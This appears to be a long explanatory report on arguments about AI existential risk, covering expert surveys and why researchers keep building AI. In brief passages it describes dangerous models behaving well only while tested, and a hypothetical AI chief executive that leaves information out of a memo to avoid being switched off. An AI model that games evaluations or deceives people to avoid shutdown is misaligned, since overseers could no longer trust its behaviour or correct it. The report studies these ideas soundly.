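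Separating an argument into its parts also shows where to challenge the sceptics' argument from human frailty. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* gives it four premises. The first three support only the modest point that restraining careless and malicious people is worthwhile anyway and would also reduce the risk from AI. The fourth is the warrant that, if the first three are true, there is little need to spend much on studying machine takeover. A speaker might well leave this premise out in conversation, and the paper marks it as the one open to debate.

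### Appeals to experts

Few people can judge the technical arguments for themselves, so most depend on experts. The philosopher Douglas Walton described common patterns of argument and listed critical questions for listeners to ask about each. *The Devil is in the Framework* (Makuła, 2022) sets out Walton's pattern for expert opinion: someone is an expert in a subject and asserts something within that subject, therefore it is true. The conclusion is provisional, and it gets stronger with each critical question that has a good answer.

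One example is the 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI researchers and executives said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Walton's first questions are how credible the experts are and whether the claim belongs to their field. Many of the signatories were leading AI researchers, but the chance of extinction also depends on weapons, computer security, economics and government behaviour, which machine-learning researchers do not usually study. AI Impacts also noted that no relevant group has shown skill at such long-range forecasts. The same doubts apply to eminent sceptics such as LeCun, who is not an expert in military strategy either.

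Listeners should also check what the experts asserted. The statement gave no probability, and someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could have signed it sincerely. A campaigner who cites it to show that experts expect extinction therefore misrepresents it. The statement better supports the claim that many experts consider the risk too large to ignore.

Walton's question about trustworthiness makes the experts' interests relevant. A warning that a product might end the world makes the product sound powerful, which could attract investors, but it also invites regulation. Safety researchers may get more funding if other people share their fears, while venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen could lose money if frightened legislators restrict AI. These interests are good reasons to examine someone's evidence more closely, but they do not make the evidence wrong.

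The remaining questions are whether other experts agree and whether the claim rests on evidence. If the claim is that catastrophe is likely, experts plainly disagree, because their estimates run from effectively zero to 99%. As evidence, the signatories can offer the kind of reasoning in Carlsmith's premises and a growing record of AI systems misbehaving. A listener who examines that evidence directly needs to rely less on the experts' authority.

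The philosopher Moti Mizrahi rejects arguments from expert opinion as weak, citing research in which experts' opinions were only slightly more accurate than chance. Makuła replies that Mizrahi's definition guarantees this result. Mizrahi counts an argument as one from expert opinion only if its sole support is a single expert's word, with no evidence and no agreement among other experts. Such an argument would also do poorly on Walton's questions.

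Another critic, Martin Hinton, suggested that Mizrahi should have written about expert predictions instead of expert opinions. With that change, Mizrahi's objection is a serious one for arguments about AI risk, because a P(doom) figure from one famous researcher, given without the reasoning, is an expert prediction.

### How far should a warning change someone's mind?

Walton's questions do not tell listeners how much weight to give each answer. Probability theory can help with that. The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, proposed a theory of argument strength built on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence:

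odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Ruth Dalby, the invented senator, gives AI catastrophe a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. She then hears a warning that is three times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Her odds rise to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%. *Capturing Argument in Agent-Based Models* points out that probabilities have an advantage over classical logic because they can represent many kinds of relevance, including cases where one statement supports another without implying it.

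The likelihood ratio of a warning depends on who gives it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, in which a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect tosses a coin. Suppose Dalby thinks there is a 50% chance that the researcher briefing her is reliable. If catastrophe is coming, the chance of hearing a warning is 75%, because a reliable researcher would always give one and an unreliable researcher would do so half the time. If catastrophe is not coming, the chance is 25%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 75 divided by 25, or 3.

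The warning should also make Dalby trust the researcher much less. Before the meeting, the chance of getting a warning from a reliable source was only 2.5% (50% of 5%), while the chance of getting one from an unreliable source was 25%. After hearing the warning, she should lower her estimate of the chance that the researcher is reliable from 50% to about 9%. She still leaves a little more worried about AI. A colleague who already thought catastrophe 60% likely would raise the same estimate from 50% to about 55%. The same warning can therefore damage a researcher's reputation with sceptics and improve it with believers, even if everyone reasons correctly.

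People behave somewhat like this. In experiments by Collins and colleagues, participants read everyday claims from sources that differed in reliability, such as a nurse or a drug addict who recommended valium for a severe cough. They trusted a source less after an unexpected claim, and they gave more weight to sources they considered reliable. Another model, by Olsson and Angere, allows listeners to treat a source's claim as evidence that the opposite is true, as when a used-car dealer praises one car and the buyer concludes that the other is better. In computer simulations, groups of such listeners typically split into opposing camps. People who distrust AI executives this much could take a warning from one as a reason to worry less.

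### Ten experts or one?

Suppose ten researchers warn Dalby, and each warning taken alone has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the researchers reached their views independently, the ratios multiply to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and her probability rises from 5% to 99.97%. But if nine of them are repeating the first, they would say the same thing whether or not it was true. Each repetition then has a ratio of 1, so the combined ratio stays at 3 and her probability should rise only to 14%.

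Real experts usually fall somewhere in between. The other nine may have checked the first one's reasoning and had some chance of spotting a mistake. If each of their warnings therefore has a ratio of 1.1, Dalby reaches 27%. Researchers who have read the same books and discussed them with one another are partly repeating each other, so a long list of their signatures is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments.

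A list of signatures also leaves out the people who disagreed. If six of ten independent researchers warn Dalby and four say there is nothing to fear, each reassurance cancels one warning, and she ends up at 32% rather than 99.97%.

These results are only as reliable as their inputs, and nobody has measured how reliable AI researchers' judgments about extinction are. Someone who distrusts all abstract reasoning about machines that do not exist yet will give such arguments a likelihood ratio close to 1, and could hear many of them without changing their mind. Bayes' rule cannot show that this attitude is mistaken, but to be consistent, that person should be just as unmoved by abstract arguments that AI will be safe.

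### "Nobody has shown that it is dangerous"

Textbooks traditionally list the argument from ignorance ("nobody has shown that this is dangerous, so it is safe") as a fallacy. *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) shows that it has the same structure as arguments that people widely accept, so the bad examples must fail because of their content. Scientists, for instance, often draw conclusions from failing to find something. Experiments by Bayindir and colleagues supported the paper's Bayesian explanation.

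The strength of an argument from lack of evidence depends on how thoroughly people have looked for that evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and its developer has tests that catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls below 3%. If the tests catch only 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flag the same share of safe ones, a pass lowers the chance only to about 18%. When dangerous models can recognise a test and behave well during it, the test catches fewer of them, so a pass is weaker evidence of safety.

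The same reasoning applies to believers who dismiss every passed test because a dangerous model might be pretending to be safe. If safe and dangerous models are equally likely to pass a test, they are also equally likely to fail it, so a failure isn't evidence of danger either.

Argumentation theory treats the slippery slope, another traditional fallacy, in a similar way. People who fear a gradual loss of human influence predict that each decision handed to a machine will lead to the next. The strength of this argument depends on how probable each step makes the next, so calling it a slippery slope isn't enough to refute it.

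### Who has to prove what?

Critics of a new AI system want its developer to show that it is safe, while the developer may prefer to wait until critics show that it is dangerous. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, point out that courts need a threshold such as reasonable doubt because they have to make practical decisions. In a discussion, people often only want to make a claim seem more or less likely, and it may not matter whether belief crosses a threshold.

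The saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is sound advice about belief. Someone who thinks catastrophe has a 0.1% chance, and hears evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, should raise that estimate to only about 0.3%. But a regulator must still decide whether 0.3% is low enough to allow a release.

Whether an argument is strong enough to act on depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that releasing a dangerous system would do 99 times as much harm as releasing a safe one would do good. Then a release is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 1%. A regulator could be right to believe that a system is probably safe and still have good reason to block it. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2001 using the example of a toll bridge. The cautious assumption for the people forecasting its revenue is that fewer drivers will come than expected,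 while for the engineers it is that far more will come and that most of them will be driving heavy trucks.

Developers have the system, the test results and the money for further tests, which is a practical reason to give them the burden of proof. But no developer could prove that a system is completely safe, and holding back a system that would have helped doctors or scientists can also lead to deaths. A fair rule would have to state how safe a system must be, so that a developer could try to meet that standard with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

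### Enormous stakes and tiny probabilities

If the possible harm is large enough, this kind of calculation pushes the acceptable risk almost to zero. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so even a one-in-a-million chance of it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Counting everyone who might have lived in the future makes the figure far larger. On this reasoning, preventing extinction could outrank almost any other cause, even if extinction is very unlikely.

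The usual objection to multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes is that it proves too much. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a quadrillion lives in return. If you put the chance that he can do this at one in a trillion, handing over the wallet saves a thousand lives in expectation. That is worth far more than a wallet, yet almost nobody thinks you should hand it over. The same reasoning can also support opposite policies. There is some tiny chance that slowing AI down would leave humanity without the technology to survive a future pandemic, and the multiplication would then support speeding AI up.

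The objection works against anyone who says the probability doesn't matter, but the main arguments about AI don't depend on tiny probabilities. Carlsmith first estimated the risk at about 5%, and people routinely buy insurance against much less likely disasters. Some of the people most worried about AI agree that it would deserve less attention if catastrophe were very unlikely.

An argument about what one person should do can still depend on a tiny probability, even if the total risk is 5%. A single researcher who changes jobs might lower that risk by only one part in a million. That small reduction is still a better reason to act than the one Pascal's mugger offers, because many people can make small contributions to a large and plausible result, as voters do in an election.

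### Why a strong argument may fail to persuade

Bayes' rule describes how a careful listener should respond to an argument, but people do not always listen carefully. The psychologists Petty and Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, which describes when they do. People who are willing and able to think about the content of a message, which the model calls "elaboration", respond mainly to the arguments, while others rely on cues such as the speaker's status.

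Collins and colleagues summarise a classic study in which students heard a case for a new exam that they would have to pass to graduate. The quality of the arguments influenced students' opinions most when the exam might start soon enough to affect them, while the source mattered more when the exam was ten years away. As in other persuasion research, though, a "strong" argument here may only be one that people find convincing.

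A catastrophe in 2070 seems remote to a busy legislator, so the names at the bottom of a letter may have more influence than a carefully reasoned briefing. Making the danger feel closer could get the legislator to pay more attention, but this only helps if the argument holds up under scrutiny. In other research that Collins and colleagues describe, people thought longer about a claim when several sources made it, which made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. A letter with many signatures and a poor argument could therefore backfire.

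Judging an argument by its source can be reasonable. The case for human-caused climate change that most people know rests largely on what climate scientists believe, and it is a good argument. A senator without time to study alignment can still sensibly ask who is worried, whether they reached their views independently, and what evidence they have.

### Where public figures disagree

People who have thought about AI for years still reach opposite conclusions, so lack of attention can't explain their disagreement. In the December 2025 version of *Why They Disagree*, Koçak and colleagues tried to find where these people's arguments diverge. They used 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, recorded between 2018 and April 2025, in which guests often explain their views for two or three hours. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI and broke the arguments into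 premises, and a third compared and merged the results. The models also added unstated premises that a speaker's conclusion needed.

This produced 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI. Of those about existential risk, 26 were optimistic, 43 were pessimistic and the rest were neutral. The researchers compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and found a real disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs. For each of these, they used the models to look for the earliest premise on which the two speakers disagreed. The last column shows how often each type would have come up if the disagreements had been spread evenly over all the premises.

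| Type of premise | First disagreement | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | 37% | 28% |
| Forecast: what will happen | 27% | 15% |
| Factual: what is already the case | 19% | 38% |
| Definitional: what a term means | 17% | 4% |
| Moral: what is good or bad | 1% | 15% |

Many of the causal disputes reflected different views of the technology. Optimists tended to treat AI as something engineers design and can therefore correct, while pessimists tended to see its abilities as emerging from a process that nobody fully controls. In disputes about jobs, 59% of the first disagreements were causal and none were moral. Most of the causal ones were about whether earlier technologies are a good guide to AI.

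Across all topics, arguments for pessimistic conclusions had a smaller share of moral premises than arguments for neutral conclusions, and speakers left fewer of their premises unstated. Arguments for neutral conclusions typically had around nine premises, and those for optimistic conclusions had about one fewer.

If these findings are right, arguing about the value of human life is unlikely to resolve the disagreement. Research could settle some causal questions, such as what effect a regulation would have, and could narrow the range of answers on whether safeguards will keep working as AI becomes more capable. Koçak and colleagues doubt that research could do much to settle whether danger comes mainly from human misuse or is inherent in advanced AI.

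The percentages look more precise than they are. The 1,072 disagreements come from only 69 conclusions, and each optimistic one was compared with as many as 43 pessimistic ones. One unusual speaker could therefore affect dozens of pairs, but the paper's test of statistical significance treats the pairs as independent, which is the ten-experts problem again. The guests were also unrepresentative. About 88% were men, and academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of those who discussed AI risk.

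Some of the sorting is debatable too. The models classed LeCun's disagreement with Yampolskiy as factual because LeCun said that design can control AI behaviour and Yampolskiy said that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. Since no superintelligence exists, this looks more like a disagreement about a forecast.

The near-absence of moral disagreement is the result most open to doubt. Speakers left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated, so the models supplied them. For Yampolskiy, the models added that the destruction of humanity is bad, which hardly anyone would dispute. But two people who agree on that can still disagree about how much extinction risk is worth taking for a cure for cancer. The method would miss this moral disagreement if neither speaker raised it.

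## How worried are AI researchers, and does worry change what they do?

The survey behind AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is a better guide to what AI researchers in general believe than podcast guests are. It is the fourth in a series that AI Impacts began in 2016. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The fullest press account is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

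In its main question, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts also used two variants, giving each respondent one version at random. Across all three versions, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

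The previous round, from 2023, had more respondents and a lower median. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* is the main report on that round. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reused the round's main question and reports the 2023 results for it. In the table, "human-level AI" means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
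|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median chance of extinction or similar | 5% | 10% |
| Mean chance of extinction or similar | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Want more safety research | 70% | 72% |
| Year by which human-level AI is as likely as not | 2047 | 2042 |

The median doubled between the two rounds, but the mean rose by only about two points, so researchers became somewhat more worried, not twice as worried. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump when very few of them change their minds. Suppose 49 researchers in a hundred say 10% and the other 51 say 5%, which makes the median 5%. If two of them move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, while the mean rises by a tenth of a point. Something like this probably happened. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 38% and 51% of respondents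 in 2023, depending on the question, had already given at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

The answers were also 21 months old when they came out, and they predate the OpenAI agents' attack on another company and the warnings of September 2026. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. This matters a good deal for whether worry changes what researchers do, since the researchers at those companies build the most capable systems.

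### More recent surveys

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. The experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks they considered each had more than a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic within five years if nothing changes.

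This result uses a far lower threshold for harm than the AI Impacts result, although it sounds much more alarming. The study's examples of a catastrophe are a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Carlsmith estimates that Hurricane Katrina alone caused more than $100 billion in damage. An expert could expect several such events by 2030 and still consider extinction very unlikely.

A poll from October 2026 comes closest to measuring researchers' views after the September warnings. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But 48.5% expected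 AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, so at least 12% must have held both views.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of surveyed researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the same poll, with those who want to stop added to those who want to slow down. Even a random sample of 103 has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the poll can't show whether the events of the summer changed many minds.

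The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-run predictions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the 2026 results, including forecasts of when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave even odds of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. These results bear on risk mainly through timing. If the superforecasters are right, there is less time to prepare than most experts think. But forecasts about software tasks provide little evidence about whether capable agents would seek power.

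An earlier report from the same panel shows how easily a forecast can be misreported. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the institute asked panellists what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI progress up to then. It then presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the others to call it rapid, would have answered 25%.

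### How far to trust the numbers

With a response rate of 10%, the people who answered may not be representative of those invited. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 round says that rates near 10% are normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. But a normal rate can still give biased results, so who didn't respond matters more than whether the rate is normal.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already expect doom, and that some told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. If many sceptics declined as he did, the survey would make researchers look more worried than they are.

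A small informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents have reasons for not responding that are connected with their opinions. In 2023 that would have been about 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who did answer, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the published answers. The answer at that percentile was still 5%, according to AI Impacts' check on the effect of people dropping out. So refusals like Dietterich's can't explain the 2023 result unless they were far more common than the poll suggested.

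Conversely, people who already fear AI may be keener to take part. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress and by paying respondents. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the result. But many respondents gave a probability of human extinction after hardly thinking about the subject, so their answers are weak evidence about the quality of the arguments.

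In the 2024 round, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered an extinction question, or about 760 published AI researchers, put the risk at 10% or more. That number would stand even if everyone who ignored the invitation had no worries at all. Katja Grace, the co-author who leads AI Impacts, makes the similarly modest claim that the survey shows people were wrong to say that nobody who works in AI takes extinction seriously.

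Dietterich's complaint about the assumption of human-level machines is fair for some questions, but not for the three extinction questions that make headlines. Those are about future AI advances or future advanced systems, and a researcher who thinks such systems will never matter much can answer zero. Grace replies more broadly that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

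Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, objected that the questions never say how extinction would happen. One of the three versions does name a mechanism, humans losing control of advanced AI, but the results partly support him. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so this version should get lower answers than the general one. In 2023 its median was 10%, while the general version's was 5%. The difference in wording therefore changed the median as much as the year between the two surveys did.

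The form of the answer may matter even more. Karger and colleagues (2023) gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for estimates in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one case where this effect has been found, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. These replies are reasonable support for the claim that many researchers see a substantial risk, but they don't establish 5% or 10% as a measurement of it.

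The survey also doesn't show how much of the 5% probability is for extinction rather than other disasters. AI Impacts admits that extinction's share may be low, because some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments. Headlines saying that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore misreport the survey.

Some critics also distrust AI Impacts because of its funding. It has received money from Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith wrote his report, and from other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace answers that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that she has published a long list of arguments against AI doom. Most of the survey's method is public, so critics can check it for bias.

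Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, thinks the survey should also cover AI ethics conferences. She ignored her invitation to take part because she doesn't answer strangers who ask her for more work. She suspects the survey is missing busy senior people for the same reason.

### What researchers want done

Researchers who see a serious risk disagree about how to respond. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic if global AI progress were faster over the next five years, 29% if it kept its current pace and 34% if it were slower. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% in the previous round to 9%.

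Since 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more, at least a sixth of respondents seem to have done so without preferring a slower pace. Competition can't easily explain this, because the question was about the global pace, so nobody had to worry that a rival would take the lead. These researchers presumably think that slower progress would not reduce the danger, or that the benefits of speed are worth the risk.

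In *AI Impacts Survey*, TheZvi, who rates his own concern as "extreme", noticed a similar mismatch in the 2023 round. He thought anyone who gives a 10% chance of human extinction should rate their concern the same way, but many researchers don't. In 2024, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Some of the mismatch comes from different time spans, since the question about concern covered the next thirty years and the general extinction question had no time limit.

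Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This looks like the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a response rate of 4%. The result is compatible with a median estimate of 10%, because someone can consider extinction possible and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist. But it suggests that most researchers seldom think about extinction risk unless someone asks.

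More researchers agree that safety research should get a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 47% of AI researchers held this view in 2016, and found 68% in its own survey. The figure was 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024, so most of the rise came before ChatGPT. The 2021 paper defined safety broadly enough to include making AI more robust and trustworthy, which appeals to anyone who wants products that work. Safety research is also easy to support because someone else can do it.

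Few AI researchers work on safety themselves. In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that safety accounted for about 2% of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022. That estimate is now dated, and it leaves out companies' unpublished work. Such a small share is compatible with 72% of researchers sincerely wanting more safety research. If they would be satisfied with twice as much, only about one researcher in fifty would have to switch. A lack of grants, posts and supervisors may hold those researchers back as much as a lack of conviction.

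Signing a letter is more public than ticking a box on a survey, but it doesn't demand much more of the person. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed early signatories of that year's pause letter. Relatively few were worried mainly about extinction. Many did not expect the pause to happen, and signed because they disliked the pace of competition between companies or wanted the public to pay attention. A signature on that letter is therefore weak evidence that the signer expected a catastrophe or was ready to stop work.

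### Why worried people keep building AI

Part of the gap between what researchers believe and what they do comes from comparing different people. Most researchers AI Impacts surveyed do not train frontier models. Someone who develops software for reading X-rays may put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and have no dangerous project to abandon. The harder cases to explain are people at the leading companies who say their employers' work could kill everyone.

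Several AI researchers said in September 2026 that AI could cause human extinction. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports some higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, said about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

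That month, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, including Nanda and Irving. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on smartmania.cz, notes that Palisade found them through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented, so they are not typical. Their reasons for staying or leaving are still worth examining, because surveys rarely cover them.

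A common reason for staying is that someone else would build the technology anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, gave a version of this reason in Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, a Turkish report on the same interviews. He said senior people at the companies see themselves as the good side and believe things would be worse if they stopped. Kokotajlo is a critic describing his former colleagues, but his account fits what the companies' chief executives say in public.

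The argument for staying in the job is strongest for a single employee. If an engineer's work contributes a thousandth of a 10% risk, and her company could replace her within three months, resigning would barely reduce the danger and would lose her her salary. But a thousand of her colleagues could each correctly reason the same way, even though the company could not replace them all at once if they resigned together.

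The argument that someone else would do the work anyway is weaker for a company than for an engineer, because a leading developer is much harder to replace. Irving thinks companies exaggerate how much they face a pure coordination problem, and says they could simply stop on their own. Yeni Akit also reports that OpenAI postponed the release of a more powerful model while it was still competing for customers, so a company can at least delay a product without waiting for its rivals to agree. Delaying a product is much less than ending development, though, and it is unclear what rivals would do with the extra time.

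Others stay because they hope to make the work safer from the inside. Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduces the risks. That belief, if correct, is a good reason for someone on a safety team to stay. The same reason doesn't apply to colleagues whose job is to make the models more capable, unless they think staying gives them a say in how the company uses the models.

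People who tried to use such influence have given discouraging accounts. Rosie Campbell, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said the company kept reorganising and became more closed, which made it harder to shape the direction of the technology. Some of the 17 AI safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) thought their own movement had made a mistake by supporting the leading companies, because this fed the race between them. Others thought the mistake was to campaign for a pause, and there was no consensus.

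Career and money are an obvious explanation and the hardest to test, because few people will say that they stay for the pay. Mary Phuong came close when she encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because DeepMind pays her. If money made people play down the danger even to themselves, company researchers should sound calmer than academics. The evidence we have suggests the opposite. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and the academics were more sceptical that AI progress would become explosive.

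That doesn't show that money has no influence. People who expect AI to become enormously powerful are more likely to join a company that builds it, and an employee can openly admit the danger and still stay for the salary. Admitting it may not even do the employer much harm. Yeni Akit reports that Anthropic planned to use its share sale documents to warn potential investors about catastrophic or existential risks. Such a warning also protects a company if investors later complain.

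The same interviews by Field and colleagues give one of the clearest examples of the gap. Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They came from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and they disagreed about how AI should be governed. Experts in the Delphi study gave most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to AI developers and to governments and other regulators. An employee who thinks the company or the government should reduce the risks can be sincerely worried and still keep working while waiting for one of them to act.

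Some researchers also think the risk is worth taking. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% thought human-level AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, and nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A researcher might accept that chance for the sake of curing most diseases, as a patient accepts a risky operation, although the patient risks only their own life and has agreed to it. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, a researcher at OpenAI, described the leading companies as racing blindfolded, able only to guess whether the result will be a cure for cancer, the loss of all jobs or everyone's death.

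Departures are the clearest sign that researchers' beliefs can change what they do, because people who leave give something up. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Coxon and the two researchers who moved to METR left or spoke out in 2026. Campbell's account suggests that influence was a motive for at least some of those who stayed, since someone there only for the money would care less about losing influence.

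It is hard to say how common such departures are, because the news covers resignations that come with a public warning but not moves to a rival for a better offer or decisions to stay. The reports name perhaps half a dozen people who left because of their concerns, out of thousands of employees, so most of the staff who share their fears have probably stayed. Leaving also doesn't necessarily make the company safer. The people who left were more likely than their replacements to object to a dangerous project, and after leaving they can only object from outside.

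## Do experts change their minds when they meet the arguments?

Surveys of AI researchers seldom show how respondents react to hearing the case for catastrophe. Four studies come closer, using interviews, a forecasting tournament, two months of structured debate and a short reading. People new to the arguments often found them reasonable, but people who already had a considered view, on either side, hardly changed their minds.

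### A first hearing

Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Gates chose 92 of them from submissions to two leading conferences and found the other five through recommendations. Most were early in their careers, with a median age of about 30, and 38 were doctoral students.

Gates put two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates asked them to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, and pointed out that researchers still struggle to express such goals mathematically. The second was instrumental convergence, which Gates described without the jargon. In this example, the AI chief executive notices that its plans fail when people switch it off, so it leaves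 some information out of a one-page memo they ask for.

Of the 95 researchers who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation. Of the 91 who responded to the shutdown argument, 55 called that one valid. A researcher who said "valid" once was counted as accepting the argument whatever else they said, so these counts are generous. At some point, 58 researchers called the alignment argument invalid, so at least 18 must have called it both.

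Of the 55 who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. They can't have been repeating a view they had picked up from the field, so the argument itself seems to have been somewhat persuasive. But it is easy to agree with a friendly interviewer, and someone can call an argument valid without expecting a catastrophe.

The most common objections to the alignment argument were that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, that humans have alignment problems too, and that testing would catch faults before release. Other researchers said that nobody would give a system a dangerous objective, or that alignment doesn't need to be perfect. Most of these objections question Carlsmith's premise that alignment is hard, and they are reasonable as long as tests reveal how a system will behave in use. The comparison with humans is weaker, because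 it suggests the danger is limited only if an AI system has no more power than a badly behaved person.

Researchers who rejected the shutdown argument mostly said that developers would not design a system with an incentive to avoid being shut down, or that people or other AI systems would supervise it. The first reply only partly answers the argument, because a system could have this incentive without anyone designing it.

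Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work. Gates did not ask which beliefs had changed or in which direction. About 60% of those who had not accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of those who had. Some of those who had not accepted the argument may have done so later, but others may have found the subject interesting or become more confident in their objections.

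During the interviews, 13 people said they might be interested in doing alignment research, but none reported taking any new action. All 12 who did act had either turned down the idea of alignment research or given no answer about it. Stated interest may therefore be a poor guide to who will act, though this is a small sample.

There was no comparison group, so some of these researchers might have changed their minds anyway during a year of rapid progress in AI. They also reported their change of mind to the person who had tried to persuade them. Gates skipped some questions with people who seemed frustrated or unconvinced, and one person categorized most of the answers without blinding. The 51% suggests that a long one-to-one conversation can make a researcher reconsider, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the share of researchers the arguments persuade.

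### Months of debate

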